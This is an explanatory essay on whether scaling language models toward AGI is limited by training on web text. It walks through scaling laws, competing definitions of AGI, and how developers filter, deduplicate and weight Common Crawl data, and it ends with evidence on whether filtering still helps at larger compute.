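# Whether scaling language models toward AGI can succeed when training relies on unfiltered internet text

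## The argument and the terms it depends on

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train them mostly on text from the web, which includes encyclopaedia articles, news, scientific papers and computer code, but also product listings, spam and pages that are wrong. They have made the models more capable largely by scaling, which means using bigger models, more text and more computing power. OpenAI and some of its competitors hope scaling will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people.

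Some critics think unfiltered internet text is an obstacle to reaching AGI by scaling language models. They reason that a model trained on errors, repetition and trivia will only reproduce them more fluently as it grows. This argument from data quality combines several claims about how models learn, and some could be true while others are false.

### How a model learns from text

The first and broadest stage of training is pretraining. Developers split a very large body of text into tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. At each point in a passage, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the token that actually follows would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this for trillions of tokens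 in a large model, without anyone marking the text as true or false.

Developers measure progress by the pretraining loss, the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. Take the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and suppose that each word is one token and that the model gave these probabilities, invented for the example:

| Actual next token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
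|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| capital | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| of | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Australia | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Canberra | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The last column adds up to 12.94, and dividing by six tokens gives a loss of 2.16. Lower is better, and a model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A model that split its probability evenly among eight or nine tokens each time, including the actual one, would have a loss of about 2.16.

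Suppose the page had ended, wrongly, with "Sydney", and the model had given that word a probability of 0.3. The loss for the sentence would be 2.27, and the training program would have adjusted the parameters to make "Sydney" more likely next time. Whether a statement is true affects the loss only through what people wrote. If 70% of pages continued the phrase with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney", and nothing else on the page helped to tell them apart, the best possible average loss on that last word would be 0.61. A model would reach it by giving the two cities probabilities of exactly 0.7 and 0.3. A model that gave 0.99 to the right answer and 0.01 to the wrong one would have an average loss of 1.39. Much of the worry about poor text is that training rewards a model for matching how often errors appear in this way. The rest of the page can help the model tell the two cases apart, though,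 because a careless page often shows signs of carelessness before the error.

Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Post-training is all the training that follows, including training on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training program rewards success.

### The scaling law and its floor

Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that it follows a power law in model size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results:

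L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the researchers estimated from their training runs. A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, because a model with finitely many parameters falls short of the ideal predictor even when trained perfectly. B/D^β is the loss due to limited training, because the model is trained on only a sample of the text and for a limited number of steps. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow.

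E, which stays constant, is the loss of an ideal predictor that assigns every continuation its exact probability. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the "entropy of natural text", the part of language that nobody could predict from what came before. The 0.61 in the Canberra example is a small-scale instance of E.

Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, a model they trained with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the text would lower that to about 1.81, but would take roughly a hundred times the computing. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that making the best use of a given computing budget requires doubling the training tokens whenever the model size doubles, which helps to explain why developers want so much text.

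The value 1.69 is extrapolated, not measured directly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts the loss of large models poorly when its constants come from much smaller ones, and that the errors grow with the gap in compute. More important for the argument from data quality, E depends on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and found an E of about 1.87, compared with 1.69 for Chinchilla's mixture, which was 30% books. Part of the difference may come from the fitting, because the C4 version forced α and β to be equal.

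A cleaner comparison holds the model fixed and changes the text. Hoffmann and colleagues measured Chinchilla's loss in bits per byte, which does not depend on how the text is split into tokens. The loss was 0.337 on computer code, 0.667 on ordinary web pages, 1.026 on chat logs from a technical support channel, and 1.111, the highest, on a collection of mathematics problems. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, so a low loss does not show that the text was worth predicting. Text that is hard to predict is not necessarily bad, and a page that repeats one sentence a thousand times is very easy to predict, but a model learns almost nothing from it.

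### Three questions about scaling

People who ask whether scaling "works" may have any of three questions in mind.

- The pretraining question: would a base model reach AGI if developers only kept adding parameters, text and computing?
- The whole-method question: would the method that developers actually use, pretraining followed by post-training, reach AGI if they scaled all of it?
- The data question: if scaling falls short, is poor text the reason?

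Someone may think that no base model will be enough for AGI and still expect post-training to achieve it. Others may doubt the whole method for reasons unrelated to the quality of the text. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, whom Musser (2026) interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, objects that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet, which would remain an objection even if every page were excellent.

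The distinction also determines what counts as evidence. The chatbots and agents that companies sell have all been post-trained, so their successes are relevant to whether the whole method can work but settle little about pretraining alone.

### What would count as AGI

There is no agreed definition of AGI, and the choice of definition can settle the question before anyone looks at training data. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a system with a single well-educated adult, using adapted human psychological tests to score ten equally weighted abilities. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning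 and retaining new information. Training on cleaner web pages seems unlikely to have changed that zero. Hendrycks and colleagues also caution that their score does not directly predict automation, so a system could meet one definition and miss the other.

ARC Prize, an organization that tests how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its test puts a system into small games without instructions and counts the actions it needs. In a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still does not call it AGI, because the games are closed and far simpler than the real world. Whether Astra meets the definition also depends on how efficiency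 is measured. Astra is more efficient than people if only actions in the game count, but far less efficient if everything it read beforehand counts too, as Bach would count it.

The most extreme definitions of AGI settle the question by themselves. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models, because predicting the next word in any passage is a general task. If he is right, scaling on web text reached AGI years ago and the argument from data quality is refuted. By Bach's standard, a system that needs the whole web is not AGI, however well it performs. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach that seems more useful for testing a claim about training data. It compares what a system can do with what a broad sample of adults can do, and leaves open how the system came to do it. Under this approach,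 poor training text counts against a model only if it affects the model's performance.

Public claims about AGI are often less precise than these definitions. After Astra's release in September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA and Greg Brockman of OpenAI both suggested that AGI was here. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), pointed out that neither had named a definition or a test. Denials are often imprecise too. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that November, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that this was not AGI, since a human had to guide the work. He was in effect applying OpenAI's requirement of autonomy, although he co-wrote the definition based on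 a well-educated adult.

### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument from data quality runs as follows.

1. Models learn mainly from web text that developers have barely selected.
2. Poor text damages what models learn, and scale does not repair the damage.
3. A model trained to predict text cannot be better than that text.
4. No other source of training makes up for this.

Therefore, scaling will not reach AGI.

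Premises 1 to 3 concern pretraining. Without premise 4, they would at most answer the pretraining question, and a defender of current methods could accept all three without giving up those methods. Premise 3 is also ambiguous. If "that text" means the average page, the ceiling is low and the conclusion looks reasonable. But the web also holds proofs, textbooks and specialist work in every field, and a model that matched the best of it in each subject would already do much of the intellectual work expected of AGI. The argument therefore needs the stronger reading, that errors and trivia pull the model towards the average, but this reading is more open to counterexamples.

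No single author seems to have put forward all four premises together, but parts of the argument appear in two well-known works. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) criticized the race to build ever larger language models on "large, uncurated" datasets from the web. They argued that young people, men and residents of rich countries write a disproportionate share of that text, and that models pick up its prejudices. The crude filters of the time could make matters worse. The filter used for C4 removed every page that contained any of about 400 listed words, including pages written by and for gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues wanted people to choose training text deliberately and to collect no more than they could document.

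"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" supports premise 1 and something like premise 2, though its concern is harm to people and it makes no forecast about AGI. Its best-known claim is that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together forms of words "without any reference to meaning", because its training data contain only the form of language. If that is correct, it applies equally to a model trained only on flawless textbooks. Better data would therefore not answer the objection, which is to learning from text at all.

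The other work, *Will scaling work?* (2023) by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, is a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic argues that high-quality text is about to run out, and that a model able to write a scientific paper would need some 100,000 times more data than there seems to be. The Skeptic says training on a model's own output will not fill the gap, because nobody has shown that reinforcement learning adds to a model's underlying abilities; it only brings out what is already there. That is premise 4, nearly word for word. The Skeptic also complains that benchmarks reward memorized facts, and that a model that can name Tom Cruise's mother may fail to name her son.

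The Believer calls most of the training data "irrelevant e-commerce junk" but sees this as a reason for optimism. If a simple program can get as far as GPT-4 on material like that, there should be plenty of room for improvement with something better. The two characters largely agree about how bad the text is, but disagree about whether anything can replace it. Patel gave 70% odds that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040, which is an answer to the whole-method question. He also thought that a model that reached the floor E would be able to automate most cognitive labour. On that view, the difficulty is getting near the floor, not the fact that one exists.

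Each premise depends on different evidence. For premise 1, the evidence is how developers turn raw web archives into training sets and how much they discard. Testing premise 2 requires experiments that train models of several sizes on better and worse text and check whether the performance gap closes as the models grow. It also requires an explanation of why models state falsehoods, or give a fact when asked in one form but not in another, since critics blame the data for both faults and may be wrong. Premise 3 can be tested directly by training a model on text that has known errors, or that comes from writers of known skill, and scoring its answers against the truth. The evidence on premise 4 covers how much human writing remains, what happens when models learn from text that other models wrote, and whether reinforcement learning adds abilities that the base model lacked. Benchmark results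 and the record of past forecasts bear on the conclusion, whichever premise turns out to be false.

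## What counts as unfiltered text, and what counts as quality

Premise 1 of the argument from data quality is that models learn mainly from web text that developers have barely selected. Several research groups publish their training text and the programs that produced it, so anyone can count what each processing step removes. These counts show that the groups select heavily. It is less obvious what they select for, because developers use "quality" in at least four senses, and only one of them concerns truth.

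### From web page to training text

Most open training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit of the same name has built since 2007. A program follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each page. The September 2026 crawl took two weeks and collected 2.17 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *September 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Only about 27% of the addresses were new to the archive.

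A saved web page is HTML, the code a browser uses to display it, and it mixes the article with menus, cookie notices and advertisements. Text extraction tries to keep only the article. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of every page, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found too many menus in it. They trained small models that differed only in their training text, and those trained on more carefully extracted text did better on standard tests. They made most of their later choices by the same kind of comparison, and trained more than 70 models in all.

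Developers then filter the pages. For an English dataset, they use a small classifier to estimate how likely each page is to be in English, and drop those that score too low. A repetition rule removes pages that repeat too many lines, paragraphs or phrases. A stop-word rule removes pages where the words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with" appear fewer than two times in total. Almost all English prose passes that test, but a list of product names may not.

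To see how much each filter removes, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied several of them to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. RefinedWeb, a web-only training set from 2023, uses the three filters above and others like them. DCLM-Baseline, from 2024, adds the removal of duplicates and a quality classifier. Here are their percentages applied to 1,000 tokens of extracted text:

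| Filter | Tokens left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| English filter alone | 282 |
| Repetition rule alone | 453 |
| Stop-word rule alone | 504 |
| All the RefinedWeb rules | 130 |
| Full DCLM-Baseline pipeline | 21 |

The first three rows are separate tests, each applied to the full 1,000 tokens. If the three filters were independent, together they would leave 1,000 × 0.282 × 0.453 × 0.504, or about 64 tokens. But 130 tokens remain after these filters and the other RefinedWeb rules, so the filters must often remove the same pages. Some overlap is unsurprising, since a Polish page fails the English filter and also has few English stop words.

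Most of the 98% loss in the last row comes from the English filter. It removes 718 of the 1,000 tokens, including good text in other languages, such as a Polish encyclopaedia, so the loss doesn't measure how much of the web is junk. Of the 282 tokens that pass, the other RefinedWeb rules keep 130, a little under half. Removing duplicates and applying the classifier then leaves 21, about one in six of the 130. Roughly 7% of English tokens therefore reach the final dataset.

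Published figures for how much text filters remove vary mainly because people start counting at different points. *Recycling the Web* (2025) puts it at up to 99% of the initial scrape. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering removed 90% of the data for two datasets, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. That is about right for FineWeb-Edu if the count starts from text that had already passed the simpler filters.

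### Duplicates

The archive holds many copies of the same page, partly because the crawler returns to the same addresses. Removing exact copies alone cut *CuraWeb* (2026), a dataset drawn from twelve years of crawls, from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

Near-copies are harder to find. Penedo and colleagues broke each page into overlapping five-word sequences and used a method called MinHash, which condenses the sequences into 112 numbers. Two pages agree on any one of these numbers with a probability s, the share of their distinct sequences that they have in common. The numbers form 14 groups of eight, and two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. The probability of that is

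1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which is 5% for pages with half their sequences in common, 77% at three quarters, and over 99.9% at nine tenths.

Removing more duplicates did not always improve the text. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls, working backwards from the newest, and lost up to 90% of the pages in the oldest crawls. For one crawl from 2013, they trained one model on the tenth that survived and another on the text they had removed, and the second model was better. The surviving pages had more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, probably because useful pages tend to stay online and reappear in later crawls, while much spam does not. In the end, the researchers removed duplicates only within each crawl.

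### From Reddit votes to classifiers

OpenAI's earliest filter for a web dataset relied on the users of Reddit, a discussion site. For GPT-2, in 2019, the company collected pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three. This method selected pages by popularity and favoured a narrow set of sites. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined a public replica of the dataset and found that 1% of the sites supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the Guardian supplied the most documents.

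C4, a cleaned web dataset later used in many other models, relied on handwritten rules. Its developers took one crawl from 2019, kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, and dropped any page with a curly bracket, usually a sign of computer code. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish the GPT-2 pages, Wikipedia and books from random crawl pages. According to *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021), OpenAI discarded about 98.7% of its Common Crawl text.

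RefinedWeb went back to rules and duplicate removal, and FineWeb extended that approach to all 96 crawls. The basic filters left Penedo and colleagues with about 36 trillion tokens of English text. Removing duplicates within each crawl reduced this to 20 trillion, and further rules reduced it to 15 trillion. To find some of those rules, they measured more than 50 properties of the better and worse texts from the 2013 crawl and looked for those that differed most. The three rules they kept drop a page if:

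- no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation,
- at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or
- at least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters.

Together the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens in a test crawl and raised average test scores by about 1%. They all concern the shape of a page, so a program can apply them without analyzing what the page means.

### How a quality classifier works

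One person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 85,000 years to read 15 trillion tokens, at three quarters of a word per token. Developers therefore need a program fast enough to run on every page. They usually use a classifier that learns from examples.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Apple and Oxford, describes the standard way to filter a web crawl for quality. Developers choose a small reference set that they consider good, such as Wikipedia or a collection of worked answers. They take an equal number of pages from the reference set and the crawl, and use a small model to turn each page into a list of numbers (384 in this study) that represents its content and style. They then fit a logistic regression, a simple formula that uses those numbers to estimate how likely a page is to have come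 from the reference set. They use it to score every page in the crawl from 0 to 1 and keep the top-scoring fraction.

If the classifier is as good as it can be, the score is

reference frequency / (reference frequency + crawl frequency)

If pages of one type make up 1% of both the reference set and the crawl, they score 0.5. If pages of another type make up 0.2% of the reference set but only 0.01% of the crawl, they score 0.95. The second type is less common in the reference set but ranks higher because it is so unusual in the crawl. A high score therefore means that a page is both similar to the reference set and unlike typical web text.

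To see which of the two matters more, Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly selective portions of a web dataset, using several reference sets. Stricter selection generally raised scores on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. But the models often became worse at predicting the reference set itself, when they should have improved if selection worked by finding pages similar to it. With two of the reference sets, models trained on the most strictly selected text predicted the reference set less well than a model trained on the unselected dataset.

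Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that such filters work mainly by removing noise. Reference sets contain some poor pages, which look like ordinary crawl text, and the classifier gives low scores to crawl pages that resemble them. This would explain their finding that training on the selected web pages can beat training directly on the reference set, even when the reference set is large enough.

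Filtering can also be too strict. Gao built training sets of 40 gigabytes each by discarding between 41% and 93% of the raw pages, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each. Average accuracy over 13 tasks rose at first and then fell. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so a shortage of text cannot explain the fall. Gao attributes it to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people select hard for it. His classifier used the same kind of Reddit-linked pages as its reference, and a very strict threshold would select pages that superficially resembled them. As a check, Gao estimated how much of each training set resembled books. That share held steady until about 60% of pages had been discarded and then dropped sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts began to drop even earlier. Several of the 13 tasks showed no clear trend, and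 the best threshold differed among the others, so the experiment does not give a general limit for filtering.

### Four meanings of quality

Critics and developers both talk about low-quality text, but they may be measuring different things. Quality can mean that a competent reader thinks a page is well written and worth reading. It can mean resemblance to a reference set, which the classifiers above estimate. It can also mean that training on a document raises a model's test scores, or that the document is factually true.

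Scoring text by its resemblance to a reference set can give very different results from human judgement. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from its published description and ran it on text that people had already assessed. On 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the filter's scores correlated at only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The essay topic mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate the quality of products scored far above essays on whether it is best to travel in a group. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays tended to score below prize-winning non-fiction and novels, and even below fan fiction.

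They also scored articles from American high-school newspapers. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food. Articles from schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas also scored higher, though each of these effects was small. For example, a doubling of local house prices was associated with a rise of one percentage point. These results suggest that a classifier can introduce a bias of its own, and they reflect the concern Bender and colleagues raised in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" about whose writing reaches the model.

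Many developers now use a language model instead of human readers to judge quality. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a less compute-intensive classifier to imitate the ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. They instructed Llama 3 to focus on primary- and middle-school knowledge because it might otherwise favour highly technical pages. "Quality" here therefore meant something close to "useful for teaching schoolchildren", and a research paper could score poorly.

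Whether the filter worked depends on the test. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 57% on ARC, which includes ARC-Easy, compared with 46% for one trained on the same amount of FineWeb. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, the scores were 37% and 33%. But the FineWeb model was generally better at predicting broad web text and social media posts, while the FineWeb-Edu model did better on Wikipedia, academic papers and code.

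Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a text's effect on test scores also depends on what the model has already learned. A clear explanation of photosynthesis is valuable the first time and adds little the thousandth time, though human readers would rate it the same both times. Common Crawl's *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data* highlights a study by Nathan Godey and colleagues, which found that neural quality filters amplify benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in training text. Exam questions with tidy answers look like high-quality pages, so a filter can keep a larger share of them than of other pages, which raises scores without making the model much better.

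### A good filter can pass a falsehood

For the argument from data quality, the most important kind of quality is truth, which the filters do little to test. Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of the GPT-3 filter on 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rated as unreliable. They found no significant difference between the two sets of scores (p = 0.085). With that many articles, a large difference would have been hard to miss. But the ratings apply to outlets rather than single articles, and unreliable outlets publish plenty of true stories, which would narrow any gap. The test also covers only one older type of filter.

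An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one page begins:

> The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. Astronauts have described it as a pale line along the ridges of the northern hills, and it is the only human structure that an observer can make out with certainty at that distance.

Another page has four lines without full stops: "great wall china", "NOT visible from moon", "way too narrow" and "astronauts looked, nothing". Both pages go on in the same style for a few hundred words.

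The second page is true, but it fails the stop-word rule because it has none of the eight words. It also fails two of the FineWeb rules, because every line has fewer than 30 characters and no line ends in punctuation. The first page passes all of these rules even though it is false. A classifier with news and encyclopaedia articles as its reference set would probably give it a good score too, because it reads like one of them. A language model that rated the page directly might recognize a well-known myth, but the lightweight classifier that imitates such ratings across billions of pages has much less information to use.

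Filters that remove careless pages may still improve accuracy on average, if those pages contain more errors. The risk is greatest with careful writing that is wrong. Mohri and colleagues say that false text that looks identical to good text could do harm, but that they did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl.

Some developers do check answers for correctness later in training, when they work with less text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a stage in which models generate or rewrite tasks and explanations. The developers compare each result with published answers, run any code, or see whether several attempts at a solution agree, then repair or drop what fails. Such checks are much harder to apply to a page of local history than to a mathematics problem with a known answer.

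### Practice in 2026

In 2026, the main question for developers is often how much weight to give a page. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes Datakit, the data pipeline of Marin, a project that trains language models in public. Datakit starts with 25.25 trillion tokens from 152 open datasets, most of them derived from large public archives such as Common Crawl. It removes 2.13 trillion tokens as duplicates and another 13.66 billion in documents that share a 13-word sequence with a test. It then sorts the remaining documents into 200 groups, by 40 topics and five quality bands. Code, prose and mathematics have separate quality thresholds, so that code is not judged by standards meant for prose.

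The team then trained just over 1,000 small models, each on a different mixture of the 200 groups, and fitted a regression that predicts test scores from the mixture. They used the predictions to guide how often each group appears in the large model's training data. A document in the lowest band may still appear, but less often. Held considers many such documents useful because much of the text a model has to handle in use will be messy. The method defines quality as the effect on test scores, and it depends on small models' results being a good predictor of large models' results.

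Other developers have replaced the rules with language models. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) presents a method in which a language model receives a page's raw HTML and a written description of useful training text, then either turns the page into clean text or discards it. From the same pool of pages, this method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as the DCLM pipeline. In the earlier example, that would be about 280 tokens out of 1,000 instead of 21, although the comparison is loose because the model can rewrite what it keeps. In tests on models with up to 2.9 billion parameters, training on the larger dataset also gave a lower loss than training on DCLM's, by up to 12.9%.

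Running a large language model on every page of the web would be very expensive, so Liang trained three much smaller models to run in sequence instead. Their decisions about what to keep matched the large model's 94.6% of the time, and they produced a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens. *ReScraper* (2026) likewise replaces extraction and cleaning rules with a single model of 0.6 billion parameters, and reports a 3.8% relative improvement over the best alternative.

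These methods keep more of the web than DCLM did, which helps meet the demand for training data. Held says recent models with downloadable parameters train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, while the full DCLM-Baseline dataset has about 3.8 trillion. The chipmaker NVIDIA took an intermediate approach with a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic data, text that a model wrote or rewrote. NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC* describes combining several classifiers and not applying the handwritten rules to pages that score well.

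### What the leading laboratories disclose

The most detailed accounts of filtering come from open projects, universities and companies not at the front of the field. OpenAI described the filters for GPT-2 and GPT-3 in outline, but did not release the datasets. In 2024, Penedo and colleagues called such choices "closely guarded trade secrets". Meta and the French company Mistral let anyone download their models Llama 3 and Mixtral, but did not release the training sets. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own web crawlers, so outsiders cannot assume that the two companies start from the same pages as Common Crawl.

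Nobody outside the companies can therefore repeat the 1,000-token count for a current Claude, GPT or Gemini model. The public does not know which pages were included, what share the filters removed or how often each source appeared in training. Some smaller developers reveal a little more. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model from the Russian company Yandex, says the model's training text combines natural pages, augmented pages and fully synthetic problems, and that the developers removed duplicates and test questions.

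Indirect evidence suggests that the leading companies also filter heavily. Google researchers write in *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) that curation and filtering are "an essential part of the training of LLMs", and that no inexpensive, reliable measure of quality exists. In their experiments, versions of Google's Gemma 3 with up to 4 billion parameters did better when trained on filtered text than on a random sample of the same size. For Llama 3, Meta used a classifier trained on a model's ratings, much as FineWeb-Edu's developers did. The companies with the most to spend on training probably still filter, though this is an inference from their research and older models.

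### How far "unfiltered" applies

Taken literally, "unfiltered internet text" would be all 1,000 tokens in the example, including the Polish pages, the menus that extraction missed and the many duplicates. Mohri and colleagues trained models on text like that to find out whether filtering still helps when computing power is plentiful. But none of the well-documented datasets here is unfiltered in that sense, and there is no sign that any current leading model was trained on such text alone.

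The word "mainly" in premise 1 is easier to defend. Web pages still supply most of the text in the large open datasets, even though these now also include books, papers, code and synthetic data. A critic can also fairly say that hardly anyone has read this text. Selecting text by a small classifier's score falls far short of the deliberate, documented choice that Bender and colleagues asked for.

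Premise 1 is therefore wrong about how much developers select, but a narrower version is right, because they have barely selected web text for truth. A critic who relies on the narrower version needs evidence about how false statements affect a model, since filters are best at removing the repetitive and garbled pages that make the web look unpromising.

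## Whether filtering still helps as compute grows

Premise 2 of the argument from data quality is that poor text damages what a model learns and that scale does not repair the damage. Small models do learn more from well-chosen text. The dispute is about what happens as developers use more compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Researchers measure compute in FLOP (floating-point operations) and usually estimate it as 6 × parameters × training tokens, which gives about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla.

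### What better text is worth

In September 2026, two researchers compared how much public datasets and public model designs had each improved since 2019. For every year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one dataset and one model recipe (the network design and training settings). The earliest dataset was a public copy of GPT-2's training data, which consisted of web pages linked from Reddit. The latest was UltraFineWeb, whose developers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. The researchers trained small models on combinations of data and recipe, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP for each, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data had the same effect as a 12.0-fold increase in compute, compared with a 3.7-fold increase for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe.

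This fits with *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, which suggests that better data may account for most of the efficiency gains usually credited to new algorithms. But 10¹⁹ FLOP is about 60,000 times less compute than Chinchilla used, and the two researchers think better data may matter less for larger models. A small model has little capacity, so its developers have to choose its text carefully, while a large one may be able to take in a lot of poor text and still learn from the rest. The researchers also think newer recipes helped mainly by keeping very large runs from breaking down, a benefit that can't be seen in small runs.

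Larger models give a better idea of how the benefit changes. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports results for more than 500 models trained on different selections from two web datasets. One dataset was a pool of 24 trillion tokens that had already passed the RefinedWeb rules. The table shows scores for 7-billion-parameter models trained either on this pool without further filtering or on the tenth of it that the DCLM quality classifier ranked highest.

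| Training tokens | Text | Average of ten tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 billion | Whole pool | 56.0% | 27.4% |
| 140 billion | Top tenth | 61.0% | 52.8% |
| 1.4 trillion | Whole pool | 63.3% | 54.6% |
| 1.4 trillion | Top tenth | 64.8% | 63.1% |

With ten times as much training, the average gain from selection fell from 5.0 points to 1.5. On the MMLU exam it fell from 25.4 points to 8.5, but part of that drop is a threshold effect. In the first comparison, the model trained without selection scored 27%, barely better than guessing among four options, while the model trained on selected data had learned to answer some of the questions.

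The benefit also varies widely by subject. On the school science questions of ARC-Easy, using the DCLM classifier helped as much as a 10.2-fold increase in compute, but it gave no benefit on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The researchers' own method ranked web pages by their resemblance to practice questions for the ten tests, and helped as much as a 4.7-fold increase in compute on average. But on 39 other tests, a model trained on pages chosen this way averaged 44.2%, the same as a model trained on the whole pool.

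All these multipliers measure how many times as much compute a model trained on the poorer text needs to reach the same score. A multiplier of 4.7 is a serious expense for a company, but the model still reaches that score. Premise 2 holds only if there is a level of performance that a model trained on the poorer text never reaches, however large it grows.

### Strict filters and repeated text

If a filter keeps a tenth of the text, a developer has to either shorten the training run or train on the remaining text for several epochs (full passes over the dataset). A run of 30 trillion tokens, for example, would need about eight epochs of DCLM-Baseline. A model learns less from a page the second time than the first, and after enough repetitions it starts to memorize the page instead of learning anything it can use elsewhere.

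In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed that a filter that helps in a short training run can hurt in a longer one. They trained models to match images to captions, using a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. A popular filter kept the 10% of pairs whose captions fitted best. When training covered 128 million examples in total, the filter raised average accuracy over 18 tasks by 7.5%. Beyond about 450 million examples, the unfiltered pool did better. By then, training on the filtered set had used each pair more than 30 times, compared with only three or four times for the full pool.

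To describe the effect, they started from a scaling law in which the error after n examples is a·nᵇ + d, where b is negative. The further b is from zero, the more each new example helps. They assumed that b shrinks with repetition, so that for an example the model has already seen k times it becomes

b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the number of repetitions that halves it. Suppose that well-chosen examples start with a value of 1 and ordinary ones with 0.4, and that τ is 5. On the seventh viewing, a well-chosen example is still worth 0.44. On the eighth it is worth 0.38, and a fresh ordinary example would be the better choice. A developer with little compute never gets to the eighth viewing and should filter strictly. One with more compute should let in more of the ordinary examples.

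Captioned images are a special case, because the training method compares examples with one another and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the pool's size. Language models also tolerate some repetition. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, the study that fitted the scaling law to C4, found that training for about four epochs worked almost as well as training on fresh text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) then compared ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline with one epoch of a RefinedWeb dataset ten times its size. Repeating the smaller, more strictly filtered dataset gave better results at several compute budgets up to about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

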